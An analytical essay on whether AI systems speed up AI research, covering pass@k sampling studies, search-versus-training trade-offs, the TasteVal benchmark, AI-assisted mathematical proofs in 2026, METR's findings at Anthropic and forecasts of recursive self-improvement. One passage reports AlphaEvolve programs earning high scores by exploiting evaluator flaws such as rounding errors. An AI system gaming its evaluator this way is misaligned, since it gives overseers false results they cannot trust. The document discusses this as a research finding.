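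If each of those steps multiplied research speed by the survey's 6.25, researchers that far beyond the best human would speed up research about 130-fold. If each step's multiplier were instead the square root of the one before, the gain would be about 4.6-fold. Both curves pass through the same two human data points, but they already differ by a factor of 2.5 one step above the best human, where the shorter extrapolation ends.

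## Whether many attempts by a weaker AI match one by a stronger AI

A company can easily run a weaker AI model on a problem many times and compare the results with a few attempts by a stronger model. This is close to testing whether a thousand copies of one ordinary researcher could match one exceptional researcher, which is impossible with people.

### Trading training for search

Andy Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) describes an early experiment of this kind. Jones trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a self-taught game-playing program, to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which training improves, with a search through possible continuations before each move. A program with a weaker network can partly compensate by searching longer. Jones found that a program trained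 with ten times as much compute needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well.

This exchange rate gives a value for N, the number of times that output per unit of running compute doubles when training compute doubles:

N = log 15 / log 10 ≈ 1.2

Adding the half doubling for cheaper running gives 1.7, the value that Forethought takes from toy machine-learning experiments.

But converting search time into a number of copies requires an assumption. A program that searches fifteen times as long is more like one program running fifteen times as fast than fifteen programs playing side by side, because each part of the search builds on what came before. At Forethought's parallel penalty of 0.6, a fifteenfold gain in speed is equivalent to about 90 copies (15^(1/0.6)), and the 1.7 becomes about 2.5.

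The exchange rate also changes with the level of play. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) repeated and extended Jones's work in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, written for Epoch AI. They also fitted curves to results from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes many candidate programs for each programming contest problem. The last column below shows what Forethought's r would be under each exchange rate, with its other adjustments unchanged.

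| Task | Extra running compute that replaces 10 times the training compute | N | N + 0.5 | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, Jones's estimate | 15 times | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Hex, weak play | 40 times | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Hex, strong play | 5 times | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Programming, every candidate tested | 100 times | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Programming, only ten candidates tested | 28 times | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

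Davidson has put N between 1 and 2, and all but one of these values are in that range. The exception comes from strong play, where N falls because larger networks can't play perfectly without some search. AI research has no known equivalent of perfect play, so N may never fall this way in research, but the exception shows that a value of N measured at one level of ability may not hold at another.

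A bigger problem for the conversion is that extra running compute can replace only a limited amount of training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson treated the trade as worthwhile until saving another order of magnitude of one kind of compute required more than six orders of magnitude of the other. On that generous test, running compute could usually replace only one or two orders of magnitude of training compute, or two to three if developers combined several techniques. The exception was programming when every candidate solution was tested, where six orders of magnitude of running compute could replace three of training compute. They had little confidence in that figure because it extrapolates to twice the range of the data, and similar results on mathematics problems levelled off.

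Davidson had reached a similar conclusion in an earlier report on AI takeoff speed. A reviewer's comments, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, quote him saying that the evidence supports the trade for at least a few orders of magnitude, "but no more without additional tricks". He thought theory might allow the trade indefinitely. The reviewer disagreed and offered a theoretical model in which the trade stops after about three orders of magnitude.

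Forethought's simulation extends the conversion between ability and numbers to the equivalent of a trillion copies working in parallel. In these experiments, adding more attempts stopped making up for lower ability long before that point. The forecast doesn't require actually running a trillion copies, but the experiments support the conversion only for fairly small differences in ability.

### What repeated attempts can do

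The simplest way to use more running compute with a language model is repeated sampling, which means giving the model the same problem many times and letting chance vary its answers. Researchers measure the result with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, which has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If the chance per attempt is 0.01%, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is only 2.5%.

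On a benchmark, pass@k is the average over all the problems, and it usually rises more slowly than this example suggests. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each of half the problems and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate on one attempt is 1%, the same as in Yang's example. After 256 attempts, it has solved about 50% of the problems, compared with 92% in Yang's example, and more attempts can't raise its score above 50%.

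In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested repeated sampling by giving models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem in several mathematics and programming benchmarks. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of contest programming problems on one attempt and 7.1% in 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults to repair, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek went from 15.9% on one attempt to 56% in 250. The best system then available solved 43% on a single attempt. Using the weaker model several times could also be cheaper. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the faults for $10.80 in total, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

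The best support in this literature for converting ability into copies comes from Brown and colleagues, who plotted pass@k against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale. Models from the same family produced curves of nearly the same shape, shifted sideways, which means that the weaker model needs about the same multiple of the stronger one's attempts throughout. If it needs 100 attempts to match the stronger model's first, it needs about 1,000 to match the first ten. That multiple is a number of parallel equivalents, and it stays constant as the problems get harder for both models.

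Even in their data, the rule did not always hold. Pythia, a family of eight models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, solved none of the contest programming problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspected that the models had seen too little code in training. More attempts would presumably have produced a correct program eventually, but no practical number would have matched one attempt by a stronger model, as one would expect from the objection to the conversion.

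### Small models against large ones at equal cost

An attempt by a small model takes less compute than one by a large model, so a fair comparison gives both models the same total compute. Brown and colleagues compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The small model solved more problems at every amount of compute on two sets of mathematics word problems and one of formal proofs. On contest programming, the large model almost always did better.

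Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked what size of model a developer should train if it plans to sample from it repeatedly. The compute needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the number of attempts, so one attempt by a 70-billion-parameter model takes about as much compute as 100 attempts by a 700-million-parameter model. They fitted scaling laws to 106 small models and found that such a developer should train a much smaller model than usual, on far more text. These small models use as much training compute as the larger ones they replace, so the result is stronger evidence that extra attempts can make up for smaller size than that they can make up for less training. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and Roberts and colleagues chose tasks easy enough for them.

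Another comparison instead favored the larger model. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), the best arrangement of an 8-billion-parameter model was about 13% less accurate than a single line of reasoning by a 70-billion-parameter model that used the same compute. Multi-agent methods let the attempts interact, so this is a somewhat better test of a team than pass@k. The researchers warn that compressing the models to save memory may have hurt the small one more, and they cite earlier work in which small models with majority voting beat much larger ones.

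These comparisons suggest that making many attempts with a weaker model works best on problems it can already solve occasionally. As the problems get harder, a larger model becomes the better use of the same compute.

### When the weaker model catches up

Developers can also make a model better without making it larger. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a model attempts many problems, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that trained models did better on the first attempt, but that their base models (the same models before this training) overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses didn't explain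 the result, because when the researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, they found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them.

If these results are right, one attempt by the trained model is worth several by the base model when few attempts are made, exactly one where the curves cross, and less than one after that. More attempts can then fully replace this kind of improvement, which contradicts the claim that they can't. But the results also make it harder to convert one model's attempts into the other's, because the exchange rate depends on how many attempts the company would have made anyway.

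Yang later showed that the evidence for many of the reported crossings was weak. Researchers had estimated pass@k for every k from the same set of answers, so a few unusual problems could distort the whole curve. Yang required clear evidence that the trained model led at some small k and trailed at some larger one. Of nine publicly available trained models, only one passed, and narrowly. None passed after a correction for the number of models tested.

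Limits on answer length had also distorted the comparison, because base models tend to write longer answers and an answer that runs out of space counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens (short pieces of text), one base model ran out of space 30.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for its trained version. With 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new competition problems, the crossing still occurred for two models with 1.5 billion parameters, at between about 10 and 60 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss.

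The remaining crossings occurred because the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer on 2% to 3% of the problems the base model could solve. On average, training still helped with hard problems. Yang describes two competition problems that a base model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Even when the trained model was given thousands of tokens of a correct solution to start from, it usually still got such problems wrong.

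A company that runs a million copies of one AI researcher could have the same problem. Where the copies consistently make the same mistake, more attempts don't help. Yang's problems are direct evidence of the lack of diversity that Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for, though only in a small minority of cases.

Some kinds of training produce gains that the original model can't match with extra attempts. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from the answers of a stronger one, extended the range of problems the model could solve. In Yang's own training runs, a model trained on worked solutions stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 4,096, while four models trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the base model after about 200 attempts and stayed behind.

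Reinforcement learning itself gives mixed results:

- In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), which tested recall of facts, the trained models' lead shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. Training had mostly made buried knowledge easier to reach.
- *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a form of training with a planned sequence of problems often helped at both small and large numbers of attempts.
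- In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the base model was slightly ahead on the first attempt at one category of agent tasks, 36.3% to 33.5%. The trained model overtook it at about four attempts and led by 4 points at 64.

The agent result fits the objection, because the gap between the stronger and weaker models grows as both make more attempts. But 64 attempts are too few to tell whether the weaker model would have levelled off or caught up later.

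### Producing an answer and recognising it

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the attempts is correct, but a correct answer is useful only if the user can identify it. Brown and colleagues measured how often a correct answer appeared, and how often it could be picked out, on mathematics problems that had no automatic checker. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama made 10,000 attempts at each problem instead of 100, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. To pick one answer per problem, they tried majority vote and a second model that scored the candidates. Over the same range, the method that improved most raised the share of problems answered correctly from 40.5% to 41.4%.

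Voting among attempts fails when a particular mistake is more common than the correct answer, and more attempts make the wrong result more certain. If the correct answer turns up in 1% of attempts and the mistake in 5%, then 10,000 attempts yield about 100 votes for the correct answer and 500 for the mistake.

Translation has the same difficulty, because software can't prove that one translation is the best. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) tested generating many candidate translations and keeping the one with the best score. At equal compute, a larger model generally beat a smaller one that generated many candidates. The best-scoring of eight candidates from a 14-billion-parameter model roughly matched a single translation from a 72-billion-parameter model, using about 1.6 times the compute but only a quarter of the memory.

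Making many attempts helps most in formal proof, because a proof checker such as Lean accepts any correct proof, however unlikely it was to be found. Tests of computer programs are less dependable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution. Of the 122 problems in their contest programming set, 35 had tests that rejected programs known to be correct.

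Some AI research is quick to test, such as whether new code runs faster, which a program can measure within minutes. But checking whether a change in training improves the largest models may take one of a company's few large experiments. The programming row with only ten tests is the better guide to research where few ideas can be tested. More attempts still helped in that row, but they could replace only about one order of magnitude of training, because a better list of candidates is of limited use when the weak model also has to choose which ten to test.

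More attempts can therefore make up for weaker ability better in generating ideas than in choosing among them. A thousand weak researchers may well think of the right experiment, but they also think of many thousands of wrong ones, and someone has to decide which to run. This fits the AI Futures Model, which has a separate variable for research taste.

### Large-scale search with an automatic evaluator

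Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, shows what many attempts can achieve when each one is easy to check. Language models propose changes to a computer program, an evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. In a small example of AI improving AI software, it also made a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%.

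Stronger models still made a large difference. FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system of the same type, drew millions of samples from small language models, while AlphaEvolve needed only thousands from better ones. The systems differ in other ways, so the models may not account for the whole gap, but the comparison suggests that one sample from a stronger model can replace hundreds or more from a weaker one. DeepMind also found that AlphaEvolve did worse when it used only a small model, and when it didn't build on earlier results.

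Later systems reduced the number of attempts further. ShinkaEvolve, which the Japanese company Sakana AI released in September 2025, found a record-breaking way to pack circles into a square in about 150 attempts. It needed so few largely because it chose more carefully which earlier programs to build on and discarded proposals too similar to old ones.

A search can also produce false successes if its evaluator has flaws. When a team that included the mathematician Terence Tao tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, some of the programs it generated earned high scores by exploiting flaws in the evaluator, such as rounding errors. The more attempts a system makes, the more likely it is to find such a flaw, so a large search needs a better evaluator than a small one.

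### Why separate attempts aren't a research community

In the experiments by Brown and colleagues, no attempt could use anything from another, whereas scientists read each other's results and build on each other's partial successes. Sharing helps a great deal on problems that need several insights, as long as someone can recognise each insight before the whole problem is solved.

AlphaEvolve gets much of this benefit because its evaluator scores each attempt instead of just passing or failing it, so the system can keep a small improvement and build on it. Pass@k therefore underestimates what a well-organised group of AI researchers could do, and a plateau in pass@k is only weak evidence that such a group would stall. Members of a real community also learn from their work, while a model in these tests doesn't change between attempts.

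In other respects, pass@k overstates what the group could achieve. It treats the group as if it could always tell which answers are correct, without any effort. Benchmark problems also have known solutions, usually found by people, so the weaker model is looking for a solution that humans can find. A research group can't know in advance that its problem has such a solution.

For the same reason, these tests can't establish what superhuman researchers would achieve. In the language-model comparisons, the stronger model was usually a larger or further-trained version of the weaker one, and both worked on problems that people had already solved. The sideways shift that Brown and colleagues found is evidence that, for such models, a roughly constant number of attempts by the weaker model matches one by the stronger. To test the claim about superhuman researchers, someone would have to give a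 human-level model unlimited attempts at problems that only a superhuman one had solved.

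## What AI systems have achieved in research so far

By autumn 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and the best systems chose machine-learning experiments more efficiently than the experts they competed with. The records of scientists' output and the tests of repeated attempts include no results like these. Such results can help show whether an AI that surpasses people at part of research behaves like a larger number of ordinary researchers or like better ones.

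### Choosing experiments better than the experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well 20 AI models choose experiments. It uses eight new, open-ended research tasks, including selecting training data, fine-tuning a language model and defending a model against hostile prompts. The best achievable score on each task is far above what experts reach, so a model can keep improving after it surpasses the experts.

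In each run, a human or AI researcher describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports the result. The researcher then chooses the next experiment, and this repeats until the experiments have used 40 hours of chip time. All the researchers use the same coding agent, so better programmers have no advantage.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, after 4 to 16 paid hours of reading about the field. Each model's average result over six attempts at a task is compared with the best human attempt, which favours the humans.

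The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a given score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. A second measure compares final scores, regardless of the time taken.

| Model | Compute multiplier (best expert attempt = 1) | Final score (best expert attempt = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
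| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5's multiplier is 1.15 to 4.37. Until December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every three months, with an interval of 1.7 to 5 months. Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, without accelerating.

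The two measures differ because the last hours of a run add little. A model with a multiplier of 2.3 matches the experts' final score after about 17 of its 40 hours. After the remaining 23 hours, Opus 5.5's improvement over a naive solution was only about 14% larger than the experts'. Each task has a limited number of easy improvements, and a better researcher uses them up sooner.

TasteVal comes close to measuring what the forecasts disagree about. Its compute multiplier treats research taste as a multiplier on experiments, as the AI Futures Model does. Each run uses only one AI researcher, which does one experiment at a time, so extra copies can't explain the AI's lead. TasteVal scores performance in hours of chip time, so it can also measure results better than the best human's.

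Davidson had to assume that gains in ability keep their value beyond the human level. Jaffe and Sherburn plot the logarithm of the multiplier against an index of general AI capability, and one straight line fits the models since GPT-5.2 well, both below and above the experts' level. This is evidence against a sharp drop in returns just past that level. But only four models are above it, and the best of them isn't far above.

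Opus 5.5 may still be within the human range. Each task had about three experts, and the best of three people is on average 0.85 SD above the mean. If each SD multiplies taste by 1.53, as in the AI Futures Model, a multiplier of 2.3 adds about 2 SD. Opus 5.5 would then be about 2.8 SD above the average recruit, which is roughly as good as the best of 400 such people and slightly worse than the best of a thousand.

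The limit on chip time also excludes the researcher's own thinking, and more thinking helps. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at low effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. When Jaffe and Sherburn made it keep thinking between experiments, its efficiency rose by a further factor of 1.38, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no gain. These runs cost 53% more, and in them it often predicted results and listed conditions for abandoning an experiment. Thinking therefore seems able to replace some experiments, which the spending data from AI companies couldn't show. But part of the AI's lead may come from thinking more between experiments rather than thinking better.

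### What a 40-hour task leaves out

TasteVal doesn't test how well an AI system chooses problems, which is a large part of research taste. Its tasks run on one chip and usually take less than ten minutes to score, while an important experiment at a leading company may need many chips for weeks.

Companies also rarely have such a clear measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had worked with the scores visible, so 0.54 understates how well the model would do against experts working under the same conditions. With only four tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant.

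The models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the results of identical runs varied, and later ignored any gain from a single run that was smaller than this variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Mistaking noise for progress would do far more harm in a large training run than it does in these tasks.

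Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality. Most tuned a known method or combined existing ones, and a few modified a component. None of them contained an invented component, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. Of the experts' submissions, 20% tuned a known method, 72% combined existing ones, 8% modified a component and none invented one. The best models therefore beat the experts at the same kind of work, which isn't evidence that the models find ideas people miss.

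*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested the ideas themselves, using more than 90,000 research proposals from six models in four areas. The proposals reached only 18% of the human level at matching the ideas that human researchers pursued. In blinded reviews, experts rated the proposals furthest below human papers on expected success, and proposals with ideas that appeared in no human paper did worst. These ratings suggest that the low match was not due to the models finding good ideas that people had overlooked. However, reviewers may undervalue unfamiliar ideas, so running the proposed experiments would be a better test.

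AI does better when someone else has already chosen the direction. Wenbo's *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes a test that compared the next steps AI proposed in real research sessions with the steps Anthropic's researchers took. Claude Opus 4.7's step was better in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos's in 60%. Together with TasteVal, this suggests that AI can already match or beat experts at choosing the next experiment but is still worse at choosing what to work on.

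### Problems that people had failed to solve

Mathematics is a stronger test of whether AI finds ideas that people missed. Generations of able mathematicians have worked on its famous problems, and a proof checker can confirm a solution that nobody yet understands.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #189* that they included solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems. OpenAI used an average of three hours of compute per question, at the level of its Pro models. If easy ideas had run out for every kind of researcher, so little compute should not have been enough to solve so many problems.

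**Minimum spanning trees.** A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Lecture notes by Qiu trace algorithms for this problem back to Otakar Borůvka in 1926. In 1995, David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan found an algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of links, but it relies on random choices. Bernard Chazelle nearly matched this without randomness in 2000. His algorithm's running time includes an extra factor that grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network a computer could store.

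In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed that factor. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, they wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra generated all the main ideas, while they verified, simplified and clarified the work. The number of AI agents and the amount of compute used aren't public, and specialists have had less than two weeks to judge how new the ideas are.

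People may already have found an equally fast algorithm. In 2002, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published one they proved optimal without knowing its running time, as notes from the University of Illinois explain. If the new algorithm only compares the costs of links, as the classic problem requires, the 2002 algorithm must also run in linear time. In that case, the AI supplied a proof that people had lacked for 24 years, but not a fundamentally faster method.

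The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices (grids of numbers) takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen found a faster method in 1969, and by 2024 researchers had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. OpenAI's October results reduced it to 9/4, or 2.25. AlphaEvolve's 2025 method for 4×4 matrices gives a higher exponent, about 2.79 (log 48 / log 4), when applied repeatedly to larger matrices.

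The model then spent about seven weeks on the opposite problem, according to a statement quoted by Gigazine (2026). OpenAI's November paper gives a proof that no exact method can have a lower exponent. So far the proof checker Lean has confirmed it only for methods that don't use division, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică*. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* outlines the argument, which starts from the apparently unrelated task of checking a list for repeated entries. A faster way to multiply matrices would make it possible to compress many circuits for this task into one that is smaller than such a circuit can be. Aaronson was most surprised that anyone could prove that the exponent is above 2 at all. Kasanmascheff also mentions a competing claim, by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun, that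 the best exponent is 2.

Two other computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that the proof also contains a new lower bound on the size of circuits that check for repeats. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* quotes Williams as calling that problem "almost a black hole for research" since the early 1970s. OpenAI hadn't mentioned the bound, and Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone there had noticed its importance. This is the clearest of the three cases in which AI found something that people had missed, although experts still have to check the bound and trace where its ideas came from.

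If the limit of 2.25 holds for every exact method, no researcher, however able, will find one with a lower exponent. That would also support Thorstad's point that some limits come from the problem rather than from the researchers. The result doesn't make today's computers faster, so it doesn't help improve AI software.

**The Riemann hypothesis.** In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured tight limits on how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof on 20 November 2026 after working on it with Claude for about six weeks. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Claude later reduced it to 76,000 lines. Anthropic declined to comment when the proof appeared, and we don't know how many copies of Claude worked on it or how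 much compute they used.

In an account that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says the proof draws on an argument Sergei Stepanov used to prove a version of the hypothesis for number systems built from polynomials. Stepanov's argument relies on repeated roots, which have no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers. Alpöge chose the general approach and guided Claude to a suitable setting. Together they found a substitute for repeated roots, a long chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested how long the chain should be, one of many contributions that Alpöge says left him in awe.

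Experts haven't agreed on how new the November proof is. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis used many ideas "that people had toyed with", but he thought the November proof used completely different ingredients. His colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell whether the proof was a conceptual breakthrough or relied on existing techniques. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports both views. Before the proof appeared, Terence Tao had said a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

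A human working without AI may also have been close to proving the Riemann hypothesis. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the independent mathematician Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete proof that had taken him almost 12 years and uses a completely different approach from Alpöge and Claude's. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces a news report in which Masullo's former supervisor, Brian Conrad, calls the proof credible and without major gaps. If it holds up, the hypothesis was within reach of an exceptional person, and Alpöge and Claude's main advantage was how quickly they found another route.

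### Does this look like more minds or a better one?

The small budgets suggest that AI didn't succeed just by making an enormous number of attempts. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about equal distances between points. Mediafax reports that a different model, GPT-5.5 Pro, later reproduced the result by itself in eight attempts. Human mathematicians had not found a disproof in eighty years, so a model that needs only eight attempts differs from them in more than the number of attempts it makes.

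An AI knows an unusually wide range of techniques and can carry out long calculations that people would abandon. These advantages could explain that difference even if the AI is not better at everything mathematicians do. Davidson's reader had predicted that someone who had memorised the internet would easily find many ideas that others had missed. The October results fit that prediction well, whether or not any single idea in them was new.

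Newer systems also kept extending what AI could do. Understanding AI describes progress from the Erdős conjecture in May to the Navier–Stokes problem in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November. If a new point of view gave access to only one batch of easy ideas, later systems should soon find less. Six months is too short to tell whether they will, and the companies may have used far more compute on the later problems.

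Tao sees a drawback to this way of working. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, reports that after the Riemann proof he said mathematicians had learned almost nothing from it, and compared the process to strip-mining. A research community builds on ideas it understands. If AI systems can reuse each other's proofs without human understanding, the drawback may mostly affect people, but nobody has tested this over many rounds of reuse.

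It isn't clear how much of this ability carries over to AI research. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything with a definite test, including improvements to AI. Understanding AI says that is possible, but that the ability could also extend little beyond mathematics and coding. TasteVal's tasks have definite scores, yet the models won by combining known methods. But a 40-hour contest may reward invention less than a famous open problem does, so the models' use of known methods there is weak evidence that they can't invent new ones.

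### Research at Anthropic speeds up

A company's overall pace depends on all parts of research, including those no benchmark measures. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for a report published on 5 November 2026. They had access to internal models, benchmark scores, computing data and staff.

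METR started with an index that combines Anthropic's scores on many benchmarks. The index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's broader conclusion that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year.

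Showing that AI caused the acceleration is harder than measuring it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it, and thinks AI's help with research now accounts for most of it, perhaps 80%. But other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Epoch AI also found an acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and linked it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step. A new training method can raise benchmark scores quickly even if people rather than AI invented it.

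Staff interviews and surveys also suggested that AI had doubled the pace. But in May, METR (2026) had judged that the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report gave little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. The November findings are stronger because METR could compare the surveys with internal data. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its figure for AI's share.

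METR saw no sign that limits on experiment compute, data or algorithms would stop further progress within 12 months. That is some evidence against an early bottleneck. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and it studied a company that was still adding chips, so it couldn't observe what would happen with a fixed number of chips.

### Earlier dates for superhuman researchers

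The METR report was the largest single reason for the new forecasts in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Its forecasters extrapolated the acceleration in several ways. They calculated that, if METR is right, AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes the revised predictions:

| Milestone | Forecast |
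|---|---|
| AI that can take over AI research | Likely in 2027; Lifland's median had been about 2030 |
| AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

The first forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much. Earlier in the year, the AI Futures Project had moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that replaces human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Mowshowitz also expects faster progress, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

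TasteVal also suggests earlier dates. Kokotajlo's August settings for the AI Futures Model assume that research taste doubles about every 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, while TasteVal's trend since December 2025 implies a doubling every 4.6 points. With TasteVal's rate, the model's estimate of the chance that better taste alone would keep progress accelerating rises from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that AI systems improve at choosing problems as fast as they improve at choosing experiments.

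They also applied their result to the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, where the loop sustains itself if each point on the index raises research effort by about 17%. That paper originally estimated an increase of about 9%, based on the speedups that researchers report. Better taste would raise the value of each unit of experiment compute by at most 16%. If research were fully automated, that increase would be enough to sustain the loop for most plausible values of the model's other main parameter. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself for the upper half of those values at most.

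These forecasts don't independently confirm each other. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead helped design TasteVal, and both extrapolations rely on less than a year and a half of unusually fast progress. If reasoning models caused a one-time jump, extrapolating from it will overestimate future progress.

### More, faster and better at the same time

The speedup at Anthropic could have come from more AI researchers, faster ones or better ones. If AI accounts for 80% of METR's central estimate, it has made research about 1.7 times as fast. Under the assumptions of the earlier models, any one of these changes in the effective research workforce would be enough to produce that speedup:

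| Source of the whole speedup | Change needed |
|---|---|
| More researchers, with p = 0.3 | About 6 times as many |
| Faster researchers, with α = 0.5 | About 3 times as fast |
| Better research taste, at 1.53 times per SD | About 1.25 SD |

Anthropic's staff used more AI, and more capable AI, over the same months. They told METR that most of the speedup came from AI assisting people rather than working by itself. AI that writes code quickly gives human researchers more time to choose experiments, so overall progress can double even if the AI's research taste adds nothing.

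TasteVal separates these causes better because it allows only one researcher and one experiment at a time. But it doesn't limit how much the AI thinks, and Opus 5.5 costs $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert. A company could run about 32 copies of the model for the price of one expert, and the model is also more efficient. The mathematical results are even harder to interpret, because Alpöge guided Claude and an unknown number of copies may have worked on the proof.

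Anthropic told METR how much it had spent on AI agents over time, and these figures could help separate the effect of more AI labour from the effect of better models. A direct experiment would run equal numbers of copies of old and new models, give each group the same thinking time and chips, and compare how much each group improved a large AI system.
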